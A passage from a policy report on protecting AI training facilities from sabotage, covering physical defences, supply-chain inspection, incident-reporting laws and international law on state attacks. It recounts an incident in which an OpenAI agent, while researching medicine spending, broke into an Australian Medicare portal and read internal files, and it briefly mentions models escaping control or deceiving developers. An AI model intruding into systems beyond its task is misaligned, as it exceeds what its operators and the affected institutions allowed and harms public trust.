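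Using the same figures, a company might decide not to strengthen a site. Suppose strengthening costs $200 million, lasts ten years and would prevent a six-month closure. That averages $20 million a year, so it saves the company money only if the annual chance of such an attack is above about 2.3% ($20 million divided by the $876 million loss from the closure). A company that estimated the chance at 1% would not pay for it.

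The calculation leaves out the cost of rebuilding, the advantage rivals would gain, and any harm to the country. A company has reason to count the first two but not the third, so IAPS expects private firms to spend too little on security. Governments could make up some of the shortfall. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper power, or exemptions from building rules, to companies that reach a higher security level.

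### Physical protection and who can provide it

| Measure | What a company can do | What a state has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Siting | Choose a stable region | Review foreign sites and investors |
| Barriers and sensors | Install them | Permit jamming or shooting |
| Backup power | Build its own supply | Approve grid connections |
| Spare equipment | Store it | Give urgent orders priority |
| Separate sites | Build or rent them | Issue permits |
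| Underground construction | Pay for it | Require it or share the cost |
| Air defence | Very little | Supply and operate it |

Siting comes first because a data centre can't be moved once it is built. WilmerHale advises developers to check at the planning stage whether a site is close to a listed military installation, since this can subject foreign investment in the site to government review. For sites abroad, it recommends examining the host country's laws and regional stability. A remote site in the American interior is much harder for a foreign drone to reach than one in the Gulf, though distance gives less protection against a local extremist or a long-range missile.

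Most industry standards focus on keeping people out of the building. Operators can protect a site against drones by screening exposed equipment and hanging nets that also obstruct aerial surveillance, an analyst at the Uptime Institute told Stokel-Walker. Radar, cameras and radio sensors can warn of an approaching drone. But aviation law usually forbids companies to jam or shoot down drones without official permission, and some newer drones send no radio control signals.

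Russia has gone further than most countries in planning for air attack. Its digital ministry has drawn up recommendations for existing and planned data centres, whoever owns them, according to a Kommersant article relayed by the business news site Klerk. The ministry divides critical sites into three categories. It recommends putting strategic sites underground, in rock or in bunkers. The second category can use solidly built structures above ground, and the third can use ordinary buildings. The ministry also wants operators to make existing sites harder to see from the air, keep reserves for critical services, and coordinate with the armed forces and emergency services.

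People in the Russian industry told Kommersant that shelters, nets, sensors and backup systems could add 5–10% to the cost of sites and services, before inflation. On a $2 billion site, that would be $100–200 million. The estimate doesn't seem to include the price of building underground, which would probably be much higher for a large training facility because its operators must bring in as much power as a city uses and remove the heat.

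Training needs less backup power than most other work because a developer can save a checkpoint, shut down safely and wait for the grid to recover, which banks and hospitals that use a cloud service can't do. Keeping New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware running would take roughly 350 large diesel generators, which typically supply about three megawatts each. Bloomberg Government reports that some operators are building their own substations, but these still need a source of electricity.

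Stored spares could shorten an outage by months when a replacement has a long waiting list, but a company has to tie up money in equipment it may never use. Governments can also use special powers, such as the US Defense Production Act, which lets the president make suppliers fill orders needed for national defence before others. Harris and Harris think such powers could considerably reduce the waiting time, though a large site might still be out of action for long enough to lose a race.

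A second site helps only if the owner can switch to it. According to Bloomberg Government, companies have had few real opportunities to practise. A developer could usefully rehearse by loading a recent checkpoint on different machines and training for a few hours. This would also cost money, but it would show whether the software and the backup copies work.

No company can provide its own air defence against missiles. A new American Patriot battery with its missiles costs about $1.1 billion, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Each interceptor costs several million dollars, whereas a Shahed drone costs tens of thousands. States also have a limited supply of batteries, so one that guards a data centre is unavailable to protect a city or an air base. Guns and interceptor drones can stop slow drones more cheaply, but a state still has to decide who may fire them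 near homes and airports.

The American advocacy group ARI (2026) argues that companies share so many weaknesses that none of them can defend AI infrastructure alone. It wants the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, which might improve coordination and research but wouldn't by itself provide soldiers or interceptors.

### Checking suppliers and hardware

A company can guard a building well and still install equipment that someone has already tampered with. Knowing the brand doesn't rule this out. WilmerHale recommends finding out where critical equipment and its software were designed, made, assembled, programmed, updated and serviced, and who ultimately controls each supplier. The draft SL5 standard has similar requirements, but would also extend them to the suppliers' own suppliers and require inspections for tampering and counterfeit parts.

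Inspections can easily miss a small number of altered parts. Suppose, hypothetically, that an attacker has altered ten of 100,000 chips, and that inspectors take apart 1% at random and always recognise tampering. Their chance of finding at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. To raise it to 90%, they would have to take apart about 21% of the chips, which would make many of them useless.

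Even a 10% chance of detection might deter a manufacturer that could lose all its American customers if inspectors found one altered chip. It would be less of a deterrent to a spy who tampered with a shipment in transit, because the manufacturer would probably get the blame.

Electronic checks can cover every chip. In attestation, a chip records which software it loaded at startup and signs the record with a secret key built into its hardware. Another computer can check the signature before sending the chip any data. This can reveal a fake chip or unauthorised software, but it can't show that the authorised software is harmless or that nobody altered the chip's design. Thiergart and colleagues say that current commercial AI chips don't yet meet the requirements of SL5, partly because manufacturers don't design them to resist physical attack. New security features take years to design, so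 an AI developer has to request them long before it buys the chips.

The draft treats outside training data as another supply that could contain an attack. Developers would quarantine the data until software had screened it, and people would review at least a sample of what the software flagged. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best screening available can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker.

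A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed protection was to control the whole supply chain, from mining the minerals to installing the finished equipment. Moving that much manufacturing to the United States or its allies would take years. IAPS proposes that governments start with a more manageable step by identifying the key parts that come from China, then moving their production to countries they trust more. Buying from several suppliers also helps, since one compromised product would then affect only some of the machines, though each extra supplier is another company to check.

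### Bombs, dispersal and secrecy

Strong defences limit who can attack a site and how secretly they can do it, even though no private site could withstand a determined air force. As Brian Levine, a former US cybercrime prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government, data centres could do very little about "a bomb being dropped by an F-16". In June 2025 the United States dropped 12 of its heaviest conventional bombs on Fordow, an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant inside a mountain. Only American B-2 bombers carry that bomb in service. The plant's depth didn't make it safe, but it left very few countries able to attack it from the air, and none that could plausibly deny having done so. Some strategists would object to strengthening AI sites even if it worked, because they believe that mutual vulnerability keeps relations between states stable.

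Dispersal reduces the loss from each attack, but it may not reduce the average annual loss. Suppose a developer divides its 100,000 chips equally among four sites, and each site has a 2% chance per year of an attack that closes it for six months. One closure would cost $219 million in computing time, compared with $876 million if all the chips were at one site. But the chance that at least one site closes in a year rises from 2% to almost 8% if the attacks are independent, and the average annual loss remains $17.5 million. The developer must also pay for four sets of guards and for fast connections between the sites. If all four sites are working on the same run, losing one could stop the other three until engineers reorganise the work.

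Dispersal makes the developer much less likely to lose everything. To stop the project, an attacker has to hit all four sites, preferably at nearly the same time, which requires more people and creates more chances of discovery. Dispersal is therefore better at deterring a state that wants to halt a project than an extremist who would be satisfied with burning down any data centre.

Secrecy can hide a site's weaknesses from attackers, but it can also hide poor security or dangerous research from regulators. Under the SL5 draft, only people with the highest internal clearance could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and the company's own security chief or site manager could certify that the building met the rules. A company could use the access restrictions to keep critics out. Excessive secrecy is also dangerous in an emergency. Police1 warns that police officers shouldn't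 first learn how important a data centre is when they arrive at its gate.

RAND's security levels offer a partial solution, because a company can state which level it has reached without describing its defences. Potential attackers would learn that a site was well protected but not how to get past its defences. At present, outsiders would have to take the company's word. Government-cleared inspectors could instead test the site, publish the level and the date of the test, and report weaknesses only to the people who have to fix them.

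## Reporting attacks and sharing warnings

A failed attack on a well-defended training facility can help protect the next target, but only if somebody reports it. A prompt report also helps investigators preserve evidence and lets analysts connect incidents at companies that would not otherwise share information.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that helps companies protect essential services, changed its reporting form in November to make such connections easier. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), the form now uses standard terms for attackers' methods, so two victims of the same technique describe it the same way.

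Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies each run one training facility, and that each site has a 1% chance per week of an odd but innocent event, such as a stranger photographing the fence. Each site will see one about every two years and can reasonably ignore it. If the events are independent, three or more sites will see one in the same week only about once in 2,000 years. An analyst who received all three reports would have good reason to investigate, unless something harmless, such as a news story, had drawn photographers to every site. But if each company reported only half of what it saw, the analyst would have only a one in eight chance of receiving all three reports.

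### Following one incident

Imagine that at 2 a.m. a guard at an American training facility sees a man photographing the site from a parked car and writes down the license plate number. An hour later, network staff block an attempt to log in with a contractor's stolen password. The AI developer rents the site from a cloud company, so the guard works for the cloud company and the network staff work for the developer. They record the two events in separate systems, and neither event looks important unless someone compares the records.

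Suppose a site manager phones the local police on Monday to report someone photographing the building. Photographing a building from a public road is usually legal, so the officer may close the case, or may pass it to a fusion centre, where state, local and federal agencies combine their information. By then the site may have recorded over its camera footage. Mike Chapman, the sheriff of Loudoun County in Virginia, which has many data centres, told Police1 that he wants operators and emergency services to rehearse together and test whether a dispatcher can reach the right person at 2 a.m.

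The developer reports the stolen password to CISA, while the fusion centre sends the number plate to the FBI, so each agency has only part of the evidence. An FBI analyst finds that the same man hired a car near another developer's site three weeks earlier, and the FBI opens an investigation.

The FBI now has a reason to warn the other AI companies, but a warning could reach the suspect. It might compromise by sending them a general notice about suspicious activity near data centres, without the man's name or the number plate. Their guards would then have nothing specific to look for. If the useful details were classified, the FBI could give them only to staff with security clearance, and a company might have no cleared staff on duty.

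The man has also visited London, where one of the developers has an office. The FBI tells its British counterparts but, as intelligence agencies often do, forbids them to pass the information on without permission, so the London office may hear nothing until officials in Washington agree. If the developers' security chiefs had a trusted way to contact each other directly, they could have shared the number plate on the first morning.

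### What the law requires

Few of these events would trigger a legal duty to report. American companies generally don't have to report crimes committed against them, and most of the laws that cover AI developers or data centres deal with other problems. As of 4 December 2026, two of the three main American laws did not yet require any reporting.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
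| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |
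| US cyber incident reporting law (CIRCIA), awaiting its final rule | Mainly larger companies in 16 critical sectors | CISA | 72 hours after reasonably believing that an incident has occurred |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Providers of cloud and data-centre services, among others | A national authority or cyber response team | First warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later |
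| EU's critical entities directive | Essential operators that governments identify, outside digital infrastructure and finance | A national authority | 24 hours, then a detailed report within a month |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |

Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but its duty to report cyber incidents doesn't apply until CISA issues a rule. That rule was still under White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk. Mondaq's *Last Call For Public Comment On DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that the government has not released the draft, so the details here come from CISA's 2024 proposal. CISA estimated that the proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations.

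New York's deadline is much shorter than California's. Pozza, Scott and White call the difference a marked departure in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The two laws otherwise use similar definitions. The next table matters more for sabotage, because an attack that a law doesn't cover has no deadline.

| Law | Physical sabotage | Failed attempt | Threat to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
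| SB 53 and RAISE | Generally no | Generally no | No |
| CIRCIA, as proposed | Unclear | No | No |
| NIS2 | Yes, if the effect is serious | Voluntary | No |
| Critical entities directive | Yes, but not at data centres | If it could have seriously disrupted a service | Only if it could seriously disrupt a service |
| EU AI Act | Generally no | No | No |

California's law covers harm caused by AI models rather than attacks on them. Unauthorised access to model weights, or a change to them, is reportable only if someone dies or is injured. The other reportable incidents are a model escaping control and hurting someone, a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly increases the risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe to which a model contributed. Neither a bomb that destroyed a training facility nor covert tampering that ruined a model without injuring anyone would fit any of these categories.

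CIRCIA would apply only when an incident "actually jeopardizes" a computer system or the information on it, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). It would not cover the blocked login in the invented example. A fire that destroyed servers might fit the wording, but CISA designed the rule for cyberattacks, and a company could argue that arson is not one.

NIS2 is the most useful of these laws for reporting sabotage, because it covers physical dangers to computer systems as well as hacking. Its detailed rules for data centres treat compromised physical access to a site as a significant incident. Companies can also report near misses voluntarily. But NIS2 doesn't count a data centre that a company owns and runs only for itself as a data-centre service. A developer that trained its models in its own data centre might therefore have no duty to report an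 incident, although its landlord would have that duty if it rented the space.

The EU's critical entities directive was meant to protect essential services against physical threats, including sabotage. Its reporting duties exclude digital infrastructure, to avoid duplicating NIS2, but they can cover the power company that supplies a data centre. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify the operators covered, and the reporting duty starts ten months after an operator is told it is covered. Some power companies will therefore not have to report under the directive until 2027.

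The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system leads to death, serious damage or another listed harm, so an attack on the building where the system was trained would rarely count. But a voluntary EU code of practice asks developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days.

### The Medicare portal delay

An incident in Australia in 2026 shows how long a warning can take to reach the people who need it. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read internal program files and settings, but OpenAI and the government found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. OpenAI was responsible for this intrusion, whereas it would be the victim of sabotage, but in both cases a company has to pass information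 to a government.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament. It dates the break-in to 19 June because it was already morning in Australia.

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by 12 August | Up to 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the Australian government on 10 September | At least 29 |
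| From the email to the prime minister's office hearing about it | 9 |

OpenAI found the Medicare portal incident only because it was reviewing billions of old test and training runs after the Hugging Face intrusion. Nobody in the Australian government had noticed it. OpenAI then waited at least 29 days before emailing an address for public tip-offs. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, first saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and reported it to the national cyber agency the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

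The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that OpenAI had taken "way too long". A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the 29 days to three, but the prime minister's office would still have heard about the break-in roughly 66 days after it happened. A staffed emergency contact could have saved several more days at the Australian end. The longest delay came before OpenAI knew what its agent had done. A deadline that starts at discovery would not shorten that delay, and it may even give companies a reason not to investigate too closely.

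A developer whose training run breaks down dozens of times a day can't report every fault as possible sabotage, and it may take weeks to form a reasonable belief that one was deliberate. Regulators could require developers to keep certain records and investigate certain warning signs, so that the reporting period would begin sooner.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they decided for themselves whether to disclose such incidents and would welcome a reporting duty, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech summary of a Reuters article. On 10 November the government announced it would require AI companies to report breaches and would create a regulator, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The government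 plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

The announcement followed a review whose findings remain secret, though the government published the 18 recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on a site that tracks AI incidents, quotes several of them. One is that the government consider a new crime for a company that "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent" harm by its model. Unlike a deadline alone, such a law would give companies a reason to look for misbehaviour sooner. Another recommendation is about protecting people who report incidents and near misses.

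### Why companies stay silent

Lawyers often advise a victim to say as little as possible, because customers or shareholders may sue, and a report can help them show that the company had weak security or knew about a problem. Congress therefore restricted the use of CIRCIA reports. Once the rule takes effect, courts can't admit the reports as evidence, and regulators can't base penalties on information obtained only from the reports. The protections don't cover the underlying facts, so a customer who sued could still demand the company's logs.

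Australia already restricts how its cyber agencies may use information that victims give them voluntarily, and the review suggested similar protection for AI companies. This could encourage earlier reports, but a company shouldn't be able to escape all responsibility for negligence by reporting an attack. A reasonable compromise is to restrict how the report can be used but leave regulators free to investigate independently.

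Companies also fear leaks. A detailed report could show a future attacker where a site is weak, and even the extent of the damage is useful to a saboteur who can't see inside. Firms that commented on the CIRCIA proposal objected to handing over so much sensitive information, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). They also warned that the broad definition of an incident would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents.

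California exempts its incident reports from public-records requests. Officials can share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). The reports can also be very short. They must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the text of the law reproduced by CounselStack. Their brevity reduces the harm from a leak, but another developer might learn very little from them even if officials shared them.

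A company planning to sell shares has a reason to delay bad news. Companies listed in the United States must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. Investors need to know about the financial damage, but a notice written for them usually leaves out the attacker's methods, which other developers need to know.

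Police sometimes have good reason to ask a victim to stay quiet. In the case of the audio recorder at OpenAI, prosecutors rely partly on footage taken about five days after staff found the device. A public warning before then might have kept the accused engineer away from the room. A confidential message to other companies' security chiefs, describing the recorder without naming a suspect, would have carried less risk, though any of them could have leaked it.

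### Sharing without being required to

The usual American answer to these fears is an information sharing and analysis centre, an industry body whose members exchange warnings, often with the victim's name removed. Banks and electricity companies have had such centres for more than 20 years. The Trump administration proposed one for AI security, led by the Department of Homeland Security, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The AI centre does not appear to have opened by early December 2026.

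The US government has created a narrower, voluntary clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, for information about software flaws. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported in July that AI developers and providers of essential services would share this information. Gold Eagle checks reports of flaws that AI models have found and helps get them repaired, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Repairing software makes some attacks harder, but Gold Eagle was not designed to warn one laboratory that someone has been watching another's building.

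Several leading developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses. Outsiders can't easily judge how much they share. The developers compete for the same customers and staff, so each has some reason to hide an embarrassing attack from the others.

A 2015 federal law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share technical signs of a cyberattack, such as malicious network addresses. It lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived it temporarily the next month, as JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* explains. A CNA report from 12 November 2026, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, said it was due to expire again in December. Companies are less likely to share when their lawyers can't know whether the protection will last. The law also wouldn't cover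 the number plate in the invented incident. A 2002 law can keep physical threat information confidential when a company voluntarily gives it to the Department of Homeland Security.

At the November meeting, Trump's advisers discussed national standards for reporting AI safety incidents and ways for essential services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. CISA, which has long worked with those services, was not part of the task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without CISA the task force could struggle to cooperate with essential services.

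### What critical-infrastructure status changes

Governments designate some services as critical infrastructure because losing them would seriously harm the country. In the United States, a designated sector gets a lead federal agency, a place in national risk planning and regular channels for sharing information. Most security standards remain voluntary unless another law requires them.

AI is not one of the 16 American critical infrastructure sectors, though many AI data centres probably belong to the existing information technology sector. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a separate AI sector that would include developers, data centres, chip makers and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. A specialised agency would coordinate their protection, and intelligence agencies would assess threats to them and share what they could.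 ARI also expects designation to bring the sector under CIRCIA. This may add less than it seems to, because CIRCIA would probably cover larger technology companies anyway.

ARI has to explain why AI should get its own sector when other candidates did not. In 2024 the government declined to create sectors for space systems and the bioeconomy. Officials said space was already part of many sectors and the risks to the bioeconomy were not distinctive enough. ARI answers the second objection fairly well, since stolen model weights and poisoned training data are unusual problems. The first is harder to answer because AI is also spreading through many sectors, which ARI itself cites as evidence of AI's importance. A smaller group for frontier developers and training facilities within the information technology sector would avoid much of the overlap and could still give them a common channel for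 warnings.

Britain made data centres critical national infrastructure in September 2024, promising operators more government help in an emergency but not requiring them to report incidents. In November 2025 the government introduced a bill that would require larger data centres to report serious incidents within 24 hours. The bill would cover sites of ten megawatts or more that a company runs only for itself, including a developer's own training facility, which NIS2 might not cover.

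In the EU, a data centre's legal status depends on the service it provides, not on whether it trains AI, because NIS2 lists data-centre and cloud services among its highly critical sectors but not AI development. None of these systems treats a researcher's home as part of the infrastructure, so a threat there would normally be reported only to the local police, and other laboratories would hear about it only if the researcher's employer chose to tell them.

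## When a state is legally responsible and what its victim may do

A report to the police or a regulator can lead to a case against a person or a company. If a foreign government was behind the attack, international law also determines whether the attack counts as that government's act and limits what the victim's government may do in return. No police force enforces these rules, so the victim's government usually has to judge the case and respond itself.

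The main rules are in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles aren't a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them, but courts and governments treat most of them as a statement of existing law. Under Article 2, a state is responsible for conduct that is legally its own and breaks one of its international obligations (Centre for International Law, *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, 2001).

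### When an attack counts as a state's act

Anything a state's organs do in their official capacity counts as the state's act, even if an official exceeds his authority or disobeys instructions. Armies, ministries and intelligence services are all organs. Iran would be responsible for its strikes in the Gulf even if a junior commander had chosen the targets without asking his superiors.

A state is responsible for a private person's conduct only if the person acted on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later acknowledged the conduct and adopted it as its own. Praise alone would not normally be enough. After students seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled the next year that this had made the occupation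 an act of the Iranian state.

Courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over a group to be responsible for the group's acts. The United States had funded, armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. In 1986 the ICJ held the United States responsible for that support, but not for all the contras' crimes. To establish responsibility for the crimes, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place.

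In 1999 appeal judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test for organised armed groups. A state has "overall control" if it finances and equips a group and helps to plan and supervise its military operations, even if it doesn't order each attack. In 2007 the ICJ refused to use this test for state responsibility, so a victim would probably have to prove effective control.

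Suppose a man burns part of a training facility, and investigators trace him to a gang with links to a foreign intelligence service. The table shows whether the foreign state would be responsible for the fire.

| What the service did (invented case) | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
| Told the gang to burn this site | Yes | Yes |
| Helped plan and supervise the gang's attacks, but the gang chose this one | Probably not | Probably |
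| Only gave the gang money and equipment | No | No |

In the first row, the instruction alone makes the state responsible. In the last row, the state isn't responsible for the fire, but it may be responsible for paying the gang. The ICJ held in 1986 that the United States had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua's affairs by funding the contras.

The looser test helps the victim only if the gang is an organised group with some hierarchy. If the service hired the arsonist directly on Telegram, the Yugoslavia tribunal would also have looked for specific instructions or later approval. If the handler had asked him only to photograph the fence, the state probably wouldn't be responsible for the fire, because burning the building went well beyond the job.

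An intelligence service is an organ of the state regardless of who approved its plans, so the victim doesn't have to prove that the foreign state's leaders approved the sabotage. In the earlier hypothetical chain of proxies, investigators had a 32% chance of being right about all four links, the last of which was the leaders' approval. A legal claim needs only the first three links, and investigators had a 53% chance of being right about those.

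A claim against a state can take decades. In July 1916, while the United States was still neutral in the First World War, an explosion destroyed a munitions depot at Black Tom in New Jersey. A claims commission rejected the case against Germany in 1930. It reversed its decision in 1939, after finding that Germany had used fraudulent evidence.

### The duty to stop attacks from one's own territory

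A state may be responsible for an attack without having any link to the attacker. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it decided that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. It said that every state has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

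This duty could help the victim of a cyberattack, who may find out which country an attack came from long before finding out who ordered it. But it is still hard to prove that the country's government knew about the attack, and the duty requires only reasonable efforts to stop the harm. A government that acts promptly on a warning has met the duty, even if the attack continues.

States disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan say it does, and the African Union took the same view in 2024. The United States, Britain and Israel have said they don't see enough state practice to establish a binding rule. All UN members have endorsed a voluntary version. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) describes the UN norms as non-binding and says they apply when a state knowingly allows cyber operations that damage infrastructure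 serving the public.

The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal shows how little the duty may require. OpenAI is a private company, so its agent's conduct was not an act of the United States. Even if the duty is binding, Australia would have to show that the US government knew about the intrusion in time to act. OpenAI itself took up to 54 days to record it.

### Lawful responses, from protest to force

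| Response | When a state may use it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | At any time | None |
| Unfriendly but lawful acts | At any time | The state's own treaties and other obligations |
| Countermeasures | After another state's wrongful act | No force, no punishment, temporary and proportionate |
| Self-defence | Against an armed attack | Necessary and proportionate force |

A protest is easy to make and preserves the victim's claim, which a state can lose if it appears to have accepted what happened. The victim can also respond with unfriendly but lawful acts, which lawyers call retorsion, such as expelling diplomats or ending voluntary aid. Neither response requires the victim to prove anything, although allies may want evidence before they join in.

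A countermeasure is an act that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a trade agreement or freezing the other state's assets. Under the text published by the Centre for International Law, the injured state must first call on the other to stop and make amends, then give notice and offer to negotiate. It can skip the notice and the offer if it must act urgently to preserve its rights. Britain doesn't accept that notice is always necessary before a response to a cyberattack, since a warning could defeat the purpose.

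A countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. It must end once the other state complies. It can't involve force or violate fundamental human rights. It also can't target a third country, which is a serious restriction in cyberspace, where attackers often work through machines in other countries. The commission left open whether allies may take countermeasures on a victim's behalf. Estonia has argued that they may, but France disagrees.

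The rules make countermeasures a weak form of deterrence by punishment. A victim may use them only to persuade the other state to stop the attack or repair the damage. Once the attack is over and the attacker has paid full compensation, the victim must end its countermeasures, so an attacker who expected everyone to follow the rules would risk little more than the cost of the damage. A government that wants to impose a further penalty has to rely on retorsion or criminal trials.

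No treaty specifies how much proof a state needs before it takes countermeasures. If it blames the wrong country, its countermeasure is a breach of international law and that country can claim compensation, probably even if the mistake was honest. A careful government would therefore want more certainty before taking a countermeasure than before making a protest.

A state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack. The ICJ reserves that term for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, whereas the United States says any unlawful use of force may qualify. A missile strike that destroyed a training facility would almost certainly be an armed attack, but a single fire set by a hired arsonist probably would not be, unless it killed many people. The response must be necessary to stop or prevent further attacks, so bombing a country purely in revenge for an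 attack that has ended is unlawful. The defending state must also report its action to the UN Security Council immediately.

The ICJ has demanded strong proof. In 2003 it ruled on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms in the 1980s, which the United States had justified partly by a missile strike on a tanker and a mine that damaged a US warship. The court found insufficient evidence that Iran was responsible for either, though it called the evidence about the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The ruling came about 15 years after the attacks, so a government deciding whether to retaliate may care more about what its allies believe.

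### Disabling a training run without physical damage

Covert tampering that ruins a training run but breaks no equipment is the hardest kind of sabotage to classify. Many governments say that a cyber operation violates a state's sovereignty if it disables systems on its territory, even without physical damage. Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. It relies instead on the ban on intervention, which covers coercion in matters a state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its economic policy.

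A ruined training run may not be coercion in that sense. An attacker who secretly delays a private company's model harms the company, but isn't necessarily trying to make its government do anything. Coercion would be easier to argue if the attacker demanded a change of policy, or if the model belonged to a government programme.

Calling the tampering an armed attack would be harder still. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but unofficial study of the law on cyber operations, records that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force because it destroyed centrifuges, but were divided over whether it was an armed attack. Corrupting a set of model weights does less physical harm than Stuxnet did. France and the Netherlands have said that economic damage might be enough in an extreme case, but losing three weeks of computation, which cost about $100 million in the earlier hypothetical example,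 seems far from extreme.

Most likely, the victim's state could protest and retaliate by lawful means, and on the majority view of sovereignty could also take countermeasures, but could not use force. This would change if the tampering caused deaths, for instance by corrupting a model that controlled a hospital's equipment. It might also change if the tampering disabled military systems during a crisis. No court has decided such a case.

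### An American company's site in the Emirates

When Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the UAE was the state most directly injured, because Iran had used force on its territory, regardless of who owned the buildings. The UAE could demand that Iran stop and pay compensation. It could also take countermeasures or, if the strikes amounted to an armed attack, use force in self-defence. In a written reply quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), Iran said that it was targeting American military bases and facilities and that its operations were "in no way directed against the sovereignty" of any country in the region. That argument hardly covers an Amazon data centre, which is not a military base.

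The United States has a less direct claim, because an attack on a company's property abroad is not normally an armed attack on the company's home country. It could use force to defend the UAE if the UAE asked for help. The United States was already at war with Iran in March, so the question made little practical difference then, but it would matter if someone bombed an American company's site in peacetime.

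A government can also take up the claim of one of its own companies, generally after the company has tried any effective remedy in the courts of the state that harmed it. For this purpose, a company normally has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated. In 1970 the ICJ refused to let Belgium claim for Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company. If an Emirati subsidiary owned the damaged buildings, the American claim would be much weaker. Other states can do less, though any state may call on Iran to stop if Iran has broken an obligation owed to the whole world, such as the ban on aggression.

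Amazon is unlikely to get compensation from the host governments. According to Leeds Beckett University's *Investor Compensation for Amazon Data Centre Strikes in the Iran War* (2026), the US–Bahrain investment treaty would require Bahrain to pay only if its own forces had requisitioned the site or destroyed it needlessly. Otherwise, Bahrain only has to treat Amazon as well as it treats other companies with war losses. The United States has no such treaty with the UAE. Hickey and colleagues note that investment treaties typically require the host to take reasonable care to protect investments, but few tribunals would expect Bahrain to stop every drone.

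*The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) concludes that companies' claims against Iran over the Gulf strikes are very unlikely to succeed. In 1923, a tribunal refused to compensate a British company whose telegraph cables the US Navy had cut in 1898, during the Spanish-American War, because cutting them was a legitimate act of war. That precedent covers only lawful acts of war, but the paper is probably right about the outcome. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, a UN commission awarded about $52 billion to people, companies and governments, and Iraq paid out of its oil revenue. This was possible because Iraq had been defeated and the Security Council was united. Russia or China would probably veto a similar plan for Iran.

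### The test for a military objective

Once states are at war, a separate body of law determines what each side may attack. It applies equally to the aggressor and the victim, so a state that started a war illegally can still make a lawful strike.

*Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a Just Security article by the legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, gives the fullest account of how these rules apply to data centres. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This definition comes from a 1977 treaty that Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined, but it binds them as customary law.

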